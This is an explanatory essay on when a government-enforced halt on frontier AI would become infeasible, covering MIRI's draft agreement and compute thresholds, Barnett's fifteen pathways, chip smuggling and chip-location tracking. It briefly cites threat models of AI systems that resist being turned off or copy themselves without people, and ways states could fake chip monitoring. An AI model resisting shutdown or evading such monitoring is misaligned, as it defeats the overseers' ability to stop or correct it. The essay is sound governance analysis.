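# Proposed markers for when a halt on frontier AI stops being achievable

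## What a halt on frontier AI would have to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building more capable ones. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to enforce a halt to that work, possibly for decades. Many of them think a halt is feasible now but at some point won't be, and they name events that would rule it out, such as the spread of untracked computer chips, AI systems taking over AI research, or an economy that depends too heavily on AI investment. Each of these is a proposed marker, an event or level after which, someone claims, a halt is no longer achievable. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the general claim: "We're not there, but it gets harder every month."

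Whether reaching a given marker would make a halt unachievable depends on what the halt has to stop, which depends on how companies build frontier models.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The developer starts with random values, then repeatedly runs text and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This phase, called pre-training, produces a general model. In post-training, the developer trains the model further for particular kinds of work, often by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed.

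Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so companies have kept building larger data centres. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the largest sites of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, and training one of the most powerful models took months on such chips. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site of that size draws about as much as a small city. The supply chain for the chips is narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

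A halt that capped chips but ignored research would not stop models from improving, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights on each piece of text. Few people can find such improvements. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that the number is in the hundreds or low thousands, but allows that a conservative estimate could be much higher.

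### Training, inference and weights

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and running the model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. A frontier training run links tens of thousands of chips or more, while a single copy of the finished model usually runs on a handful. Companies fill whole data centres with inference because they run many copies for many customers.

A finished model is also a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B, and they cannot take it back.

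This is why most plans for a halt aim at training. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a group of academic researchers concede that it may be impossible to detect someone who evades a halt by training a small model on a single computer. But they reckon that going well beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The group proposes that, for perhaps ten years, factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips for existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher in the group, explains the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

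Training and inference are harder to separate on today's general-purpose chips. When a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, the model first has to produce huge numbers of attempts, which is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts those attempts as inference inside the company, along with the work of the company's own coding agents. An inspector who establishes that a data centre is running only inference would still have to find out what the inference is for.

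### Halt, shutdown, pause and pacing

A halt on development would leave existing systems available. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that governments could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. Businesses could keep finding uses for the models, and researchers could keep studying them. A halt would mainly deprive people of future models and hurt investors who had counted on them.

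A pause is a stop after which work is expected to resume. The best-known request for one, an open letter of March 2023, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The term is used loosely. The ten-year scheme for inference-only chips is called a "hardwired pause", although it would effectively be a halt for as long as it lasted.

Pacing means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the advance of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", in the wording that Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports pacing and calls a pause a blunder, on the ground that development would later resume from a worse position. He separates three ways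 of doing it:

- Input limits reduce the resources, above all compute, that go into making models better.
- Safety gates let development continue until a model reaches some danger level, and then require evidence of safety before it goes further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period.

Fist, Khan and colleagues combine two of these in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and push any company that crossed one to move resources away from the riskiest research. Safety gates can come too late, because they usually take effect when a model is already close to dangerous. By then, as 80,000 Hours notes, the model exists and someone could steal it.

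### One company, one state, or an agreement

A single company can stop on its own, and OpenAI briefly held back its largest training run in 2026. But while a company is stopped, its rivals gain customers, investors and researchers, so a company that expects the race to continue has little reason to stop for long. Some campaigners ask companies to stop anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argues against it. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi defends asking people to stop building something that might kill everyone.

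A state can bind every company on its territory, but companies abroad could continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates cover the time to reach the existing frontier and leave open how far beyond it the danger lies. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress or the White House might constrain AI progress without any deal with China, though he has in mind pacing, which is less demanding than a halt.

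That leaves an agreement between states. Rival governments would not take each other's word, so each needs verification, a way to check that the other is keeping to the terms. Most of the proposed markers threaten this kind of halt, and one group has drafted such an agreement clause by clause.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft, which has fifteen articles with commentary, is the most detailed design for a halt so far. They describe its numbers as best guesses, and no government has adopted it.

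The core is a pair of compute thresholds, with a separate limit on post-training.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; only techniques from an approved list; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions in fields such as self-driving cars and medicine |
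| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including further training of any model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

(A commentary note in the draft describes the middle band as needing reports but no approval. The article itself requires approval from both inspectors.)

The upper threshold is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal to train, and a run at the limit costs only around a million dollars. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds pointed out that existing laws set theirs much higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. MIRI's team replies that nobody can tell what a model will be capable of before training it, or how much compute a dangerous one needs, and that more efficient training will weaken any fixed ceiling in the time it takes to negotiate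 one. They acknowledge that they are betting 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins. Another commenter thinks 10²⁰ might be enough, which is roughly what a single modern chip can do in a day. Nobody has shown that this is true, but the draft has no way to rule it out, and if it were true, no compute ceiling could be enforced and the whole design would fail.

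Governments would enforce the thresholds by controlling the chips. Computing power is measured against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of 2025, rated at 990 trillion operations per second. States would have 120 days to locate and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000. In that time, they would also have to move each cluster into a declared facility or declare the one it already occupies. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

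The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and 730 days to perform 10²⁴, and real training runs fall short of the rated speed. An owner below the registration limit would have to train illegally for two years or more to cross the upper threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full rated speed would cross it in under three hours. MIRI's team concede that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably escape reliable monitoring, but this gap is tolerable because such clusters are so slow.

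The articles on research respond to the leak described earlier. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, they restrict work on training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or cut the compute required. They also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on techniques for spreading a training run across many sites, which would undermine monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most intrusive part of the design. They say they dislike it but include it because limits on chips alone would not last.

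Inspectors would have physical access to the declared facilities, and states could request short-notice "challenge inspections". The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. Both countries would run their own intelligence efforts to check compliance. The draft allows sanctions against a state or group that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

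MIRI's draft would let data centres keep serving existing models under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, although some small clusters would have to move to larger sites and be used remotely. Hobbyists could train small models freely. People could also keep using open-weight models already in circulation, because MIRI sees no feasible way to prevent this and aims only to stop large modifications. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. The permissive treatment of inference also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues write that once a company has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, or could automate much of AI research, the rules would have to cover inference too, and those controls would be more invasive.

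So the design is itself time-limited. The 2025 version of the paper said it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" and that advances in AI could weaken it. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated that judgement, including the word "today", when they published the paper under the same title in July 2026. Both versions acknowledged that the political will was missing. Nautilus reports that by late 2026 the governments of the United States and China had still refused to slow AI through regulation.

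### Looser designs

Other plans require less. One, known as Plan A, also depends on a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them.

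Larsen and Dean's proposal could begin with the companies themselves. Each company would log all its computing work, sort it by whether it makes models more capable, and publish the share in each category after an independent audit. It would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. In their hypothetical example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

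This is pacing, and Larsen and Dean expect it to be insufficient on its own; they want governments to use the year to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place. It also depends on a classification that they admit is hard to define precisely, since much safety work also improves capabilities. Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. The limits are attractive because companies could start without a treaty, and the audited logs would already exist if a government later required something stricter.

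## What it means for a halt to become infeasible

The governments of the United States and China show no sign of wanting to halt frontier AI, so in one sense a halt is already out of reach. But people who warn that a halt will become infeasible mean that governments could change their minds and find that it no longer helped.

Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, offers a definition in *The Closing Window* (2026). The major governments still have the option of restraint if, were they to decide that the risks of further frontier development were unacceptable, they could impose restrictions strong enough to deal with those risks. Otherwise, they have lost it.

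Because the definition starts from governments that are already convinced, their present lack of interest doesn't count as a loss of the option. The option is lost if they couldn't act once convinced, and acting takes more than technical means. A convinced government might face voters who reject restrictions, companies strong enough to block them, or a rival state that refuses inspections. Barnett treats all of these as ways to lose the option. Strictly, the definition covers a company that stops a convinced government from acting but not one that keeps a government from ever becoming convinced, and Barnett doesn't separate the two.

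How strong the restrictions must be depends on which models exist. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that would, or be modified to do either. Until such a model exists, governments only have to control training, as in MIRI's draft. After that, they also have to control inference, even on very small clusters. A halt could therefore become infeasible overnight, even if governments kept all their powers, because they would have to control more than they can.

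A halt can also become more disruptive without becoming infeasible, because a harsher version may still be possible when a milder one no longer is. Suppose a state finds a way to fool the devices that monitor its chips. Other states could no longer trust those devices to tell training from inference, but they could still insist that everyone disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that the power is off. That would stop training, but it would also end most use of existing AI, which MIRI's draft is meant to protect.

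A halt of a given kind is infeasible when the governments it depends on could no longer impose and sustain it, even if they decided they should. The same losses would affect pacing. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. He makes an exception for looser approaches, such as legal liability or company safety reports, which don't need comprehensive monitoring of training.

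### Points of no return

AI safety researchers were using the phrase "point of no return" before anyone had drafted a detailed agreement. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people planning careers around AI risk should ask when people like themselves would lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, rather than when AI systems might take control of the world. That loss could happen years before a takeover. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same distinction for climate change, where the last chance to prevent the effects may pass long before anyone feels them.

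Kokotajlo gave three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI system that is still contained. Nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their improvement.
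- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take AI risk seriously.

In the last example, inspectors could still find the chips and an agreement would still work if governments signed one, so a halt would be feasible by Barnett's test even though Kokotajlo's point of no return had passed. Conversely, chips might spread so widely that no government could enforce a halt, while researchers still had a good chance of making advanced AI safe by technical means. So even if a halt has become infeasible, it may still be possible to do something about the risk.

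Gabriel Alfour proposed two points of no return in a 2025 LessWrong essay, *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. The hard point comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could turn the systems off but will not want to, because the economy, the military, relations between states or even people's romantic lives have become intertwined with them. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as irreversible as the hard one and will quite likely come first, and that people worried about AI give it too little attention.

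Both of Alfour's points concern turning off systems that already exist, whereas a halt on development can leave them running. People might refuse to give up a chatbot they rely on and still accept that its maker will never release a stronger one. So the soft point threatens a shutdown more directly than it threatens a halt. It would also defeat a halt if the existing models were dangerous enough that governments had to restrict inference. It could do so too if the economy came to depend on AI getting better, which is a stronger dependence than relying on the AI already in use. Barnett sees some of this in current data-centre construction, which investors are financing on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. The hard point threatens a halt more clearly, because if nobody could switch off an AI system able to do AI research, no government could stop the research either.

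### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett's paper lists fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, that could take away governments' option of restraint. He sorts them into four groups: failures to find and monitor chips; changes that weaken a limit on training compute, by letting developers build dangerous models below it or without being detected; the creation and release of dangerous models; and political obstacles. He also rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

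| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
| Weaker training thresholds | None | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including running models for longer to get better results |
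| Dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of models that can operate and copy themselves without people |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | None |

Of the fifteen proposed markers, four are reversible, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. Those five all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot reliably destroy. The markers involving chips, institutions and alliances are all in the other two groups, because governments can at least in principle seize a chip or rebuild an alliance.

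Barnett's ratings are coarse judgements. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and that one rating covers two different situations. He writes that a wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible. He thinks governments would have a better chance of undoing the damage if a state had put many chips in hidden facilities, although undoing it would take a lot of political support.

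He then asks of each pair of pathways whether one could directly cause the other or make its effects worse. Untracked chips, for example, worsen the effects of algorithmic progress, which lets developers train a given model with less compute. Governments that know where nearly all the chips are can respond to this progress by lowering the compute threshold and watching smaller clusters. But if many chips are missing, each efficiency gain makes those chips more useful to anyone who wants to train a dangerous model in secret.

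Subversion of monitoring is one pathway that can cause others. If a state could make its chips report false information, or if its rivals believed it could, an agreement based on those reports would give its rivals little assurance. Barnett lists refusal of international verification as a possible direct result. That refusal could in turn directly cause research restrictions to fail or lead to the development of a dangerous model.

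This chain starts with two pathways that Barnett rates as reversible and can end with one that he rates as almost impossible to reverse. A reversible rating therefore means only that a government could undo that particular change. Waiting to do so is still risky, because something permanent may happen in the meantime. Most of the chains lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks that eight of the other fourteen pathways could cause it directly, and that growing dependence on AI would make its effects worse.

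### Does a point of no return exist?

Some readers of these essays doubt that the idea makes sense, and their objections apply to most of the proposed markers.

Alfour's essay also defined the soft point as the stage when too little geopolitical will remains to turn AI off. A commenter objected that this will is absent now but might appear later and then disappear again, so its absence can't be a point of no return. Alfour answered that he had meant a more permanent condition, in which governments and societies could become so captive to AI interests that there is "not really any independent will to govern left". He also believes that one related point has already passed, because he finds it hard to imagine a single G20 country now deciding on its own to make a ban on superintelligence its priority. The commenter could easily imagine this happening, since China's leader might conclude that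 superintelligence has to be stopped and put the whole state behind that aim, or mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI party to power in a democracy.

Present evidence favors the commenter. Barnett rates three of his five political pathways as reversible, and he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. Anyone who claims that political will is permanently gone has to explain what will prevent its return. A lack of will is not itself a point of no return, but governments are likely to pass one while it lasts. The commenter conceded that the four years between elections are a very long time given how fast AI is developing. If governments need ten years to become convinced and dangerous models arrive in five, they will be convinced too late.

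Another objection is that influence declines gradually, with no particular moment at which it runs out. A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* illustrated part of this with a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) every second. If someone has a net that can hold X units, the last moment to catch the ball comes X/9.8 seconds after its release, which is five seconds for a net that holds 49 units and ten for one that holds 98. No one can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without specifying the net.

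Whether a halt is feasible depends on what governments are prepared to do to enforce it. A few thousand hidden chips might ruin an agreement that relies on owners to register them, but might be manageable for governments that use intelligence services, sanctions and, in the extreme, force. So nobody can judge whether a marker makes a halt infeasible without specifying the kind of halt and how hard governments would try to enforce it.

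The same commenter thought that even with this correction there would probably be no identifiable point, because people have been losing a little influence over AI for as long as anyone has failed to act. The commenter's example was the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960. Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss of control over several years in his post, but the commenter thought he treated this as an afterthought. Kokotajlo agreed that a point of no return is relative to a particular group of people and what they can do. He replied that he measures the loss against the influence they have now, and that his point of no return is when most of that influence disappears.

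I would not want to infer too much from a gradual decline in either direction.

A halt can go from feasible to infeasible even if the decline is gradual and any exact date for the change is arbitrary. Some markers also happen on a particular day, such as a company publishing a model's weights, while others build up over months, such as the number of untracked chips in the world.

A further objection is that governments may recognise a threshold only after they have crossed it. Barnett accepts this. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. His answer is that governments should act early, with measures that cost relatively little and fall well short of a halt:

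- find out where AI chips are, and keep track of new ones;
- keep chip production concentrated in a few places;
- pay for research on ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- require companies to report on their models' capabilities;
- begin talks between the United States and China.

This is a reasonable case for modest precautions, but if nobody can locate the threshold, neither Barnett nor people who think it is already too late can show whether it has been crossed. The argument also weakens as the measures become more burdensome, because it includes no estimate of how much risk each one removes. Barnett's institute favours a halt, so it has an interest in persuading governments to act soon, but a government that only wanted to keep its options open would also have reason to adopt his recommendations.

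### Collingridge and Hughes

The problem of having to act before the evidence arrives is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and costly. Researchers still use this idea, known as Collingridge's dilemma or the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews his work in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

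Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people could correct later. Barnett's recommendations follow the same logic, since a register of chips commits nobody to a halt but makes one easier to impose. The dilemma doesn't establish that late control is impossible, though Collingridge thought it often was. Late control may still be possible even when it is slow and costly. For AI, slowness may be the more serious problem, if capabilities advance faster than governments can respond.

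The historian Thomas Hughes offered an explanation of why control gets harder. He studied how electric power networks grew, treating them as systems of companies and other institutions as well as machines. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes thought that social pressures and constraints shape such a system along with its technical possibilities, so technology alone does not determine how it develops. But a large system acquires what he called technological momentum, which he discussed in a later chapter, *Technological momentum* (Hughes, 1994). A mature system is harder for society to shape than a young one because companies have invested in equipment, workers have specialised skills, and many people's incomes depend on the system continuing as it is.

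In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes rejected the idea that technology is an unstoppable juggernaut that drags society behind it. One of his examples was Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils held up electrification for many years. This example is only modest evidence about AI, because the electrical industry was young and the delay was temporary.

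Momentum is a good description of the economic and political markers, such as investment, company influence and public dependence, because resistance to a halt builds up over time and a strong enough push could in principle overcome it. The term fits poorly once someone publishes a dangerous model, because copies then exist in unknown places and no amount of political effort can confirm that every one is gone.

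### Four questions for any marker

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask about each proposed marker:

1. What does it remove? It might take away governments' ability to detect violations, their ability to stop them, or the political support they need to try.
2. Where is the threshold? A claim that there are "too many" chips or "too much" dependence needs an amount, or at least a reason to think that one exists.
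3. Can anyone reverse it? If so, who could do it, and could they do it before something irreversible followed?
4. Which kind of halt does it defeat? The answer may differ for a company that stops alone, a single state, a strict international agreement and a looser one.

Suppose that the United States and China have agreed to a halt, but a third country, the fictional Norland, has not. Norland keeps 5,000 H100 chips at a military base and refuses to admit inspectors. A newspaper declares that the halt is now impossible.

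Other governments can no longer be sure that a halt is being observed, because they cannot see what Norland's chips are doing. The United States and China may each suspect the other of secretly renting them. Other governments still know where the base is, and they can watch its power supply and stop selling Norland new chips.

The threshold depends on what the halt is meant to prevent. At full rated speed, Norland's 5,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in a little over two days. Norland passed the threshold for that agreement long before it had 5,000 chips, since about 32 of them could reach the ceiling in a year. If the aim is only to stop anyone from going well beyond the best existing models, and doing so would take 200,000 H100s for six months, Norland would need 20 years, or two years if better algorithms cut the compute required to a tenth.

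Other governments could probably reverse the situation. The chips are all in one place, and Norland might give way to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the threat of force. Barnett thinks a small number of uncooperative states might be manageable this way. Governments would lose this chance if Norland used the chips to train a dangerous model, because nobody could then verify that it had deleted every copy.

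Norland doesn't affect whether an American company can stop on its own or whether Congress can ban frontier training in the United States. It does undermine a strict worldwide ceiling like the one in MIRI's draft, at least until Norland joins or gives up its chips, so the newspaper would be right only about that kind of halt. A looser agreement aimed at the largest training runs could last for years if governments also slowed the research that makes training cheaper.

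The answers would change again if Norland had sold the same 5,000 chips to 5,000 different people. Inspectors would have little hope of finding them all. But a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft, so the scattered chips would matter only if their owners could link them or if training required much less compute.

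## Untracked chips and cheaper training

A halt enforced through chips fails once someone can combine enough unregistered computing power to train a dangerous model. This is why Norland, with thousands of chips in one place, could break a strict halt, while 5,000 people with one chip each could not. Sales and smuggling increase the number of chips outside any register. Better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs, and methods for training across many sites make scattered chips more useful.

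### New chips and old ones

New chips are much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, because the supply chain is so narrow. *If Anyone Builds It* compares ASML's most advanced lithography machine to a school bus in size, and puts its weight at 200 tons and its price in the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the book, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. A manufacturing method that didn't need a giant factory would make new chips harder to track, but he thinks one is unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

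A second chip supply chain is growing in China. Mint reports an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese firms supplied 40% of the country's AI processors in 2025 and could supply almost 90% in 2028. Their products are still well behind the best foreign ones, and only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable. If China joined a halt, inspectors would have a manageable number of extra factories to visit. If it stayed out, other governments would learn less about its chips from Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records.

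Chips become harder to follow after they leave the factory because they pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers containing his company's chips had been smuggled into China. He said the leak was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In one recent case, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

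### How many chips have been smuggled

The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so one newer chip can count as several. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, which is fairly direct evidence for the low end of the range. The higher figures depend on estimates of undetected smuggling.

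Trade statistics give some further evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling, though two countries' trade figures can disagree for other reasons.

The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, has a lower figure. According to Mint, the institute estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's supply of computing power. The figure may be lower partly because the institute also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is nearly a quarter of the supply. Without the rented power, the smuggled share would be a little over a quarter.

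These figures all measure violations of American export rules, but a smuggled chip is not necessarily untracked. It may sit in a large data centre that satellites can see and the Chinese government knows about. If China joined a halt, it would have to declare such chips along with the rest, but the declaration would be hard to check. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so investigators could not trace them through payments or shipping documents. If China declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the other parties could not tell from Epoch's range whether that was all of them or fewer than half.

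Governments may also deliberately keep chips untracked. Barnett suggests that a state expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors see chips at its military sites. A state that had done neither would still have to convince its rivals that it hadn't.

### Computing power in known data centres

Smuggled chips are small enough to move in ordinary freight, but a site that uses 100,000 of them is hard to hide. Satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and heat. A state could put the data centre inside a mountain and generate the electricity there, but it would have to bring in fuel. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 chips about twenty. It concludes that states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than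 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* gives the best public figure for the share of the world's AI computing power in known large data centres. On 16 September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total. The largest of these, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. The project began by tracking 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Much of the increase comes from Epoch studying more sites, so it doesn't show that chips are becoming more concentrated.

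The other 56% isn't necessarily hidden. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images, then examines permits and company disclosures. A government could find more, since it can demand records from chip sellers, electricity suppliers and data-centre owners. Ownership is also more concentrated than the map of known sites suggests. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To register most of the world's AI chips, the US government could start by asking these five companies, all of which are American.

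### The share that is untracked and the number

The ownership figures also show why the share can mislead. The share owned by everyone other than those five companies fell from 37% to 29%, but they still owned more chips than before because the total was growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the same way, the number of untracked chips could rise even while governments tracked a growing share of the total.

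For a halt, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world total. An H100 at full rated speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so about 3,200 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, so 3,200 chips would be about 0.02% of it. Governments could track 99.9% of the world's AI computing power and still miss 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than four such runs a year at full rated speed. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, but even three times as many chips per run would be less than 0.1% of the total.

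The result depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If training one takes 200,000 H100s for six months, as in one version of the Norland example, a secret developer with a year to spare would need about 100,000. That is still under 1% of the January total, but that many chips in one place would be visible.

The share of the world's chips that is untracked matters more for pacing, in which legal development continues at a reduced speed. A secret developer with 0.1% of the chips then falls further behind every month and gains little by cheating. Under a halt, the best legal models stop improving, so the same developer can eventually overtake them by running its chips for longer. A halt therefore requires tracking a larger share of the world's chips than pacing does, and the required share rises as the total number of chips grows.

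Governments could stop the number of untracked chips from growing by tracking or shutting down production, and the chips already missing would gradually fail. Recovering those chips would be much harder.

### Nvidia's location tool

Chip companies have recently begun to do more to track their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, but those checks depend on the customer's cooperation. The Korea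 Times reports that Nvidia put one buyer, Megaspeed, on a no-sale list after inspectors could not access some shipments, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of covered models and no consequence for providers that decline. It also gave no total to compare with the 100,000 GPUs, but their share must be small. Even if each were worth five H100s, together they would make up about 3% of the world total in January 2026, and that total has grown since then.

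The technique, which times signals between a chip and trusted servers to narrow down where the chip is, also has limits. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. That is precise enough to show that a server sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but not to tell one data centre from its neighbour. The technique also doesn't show who is using the chip. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two latest chip generations, so it doesn't cover the H100s already in circulation. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to fake a location.

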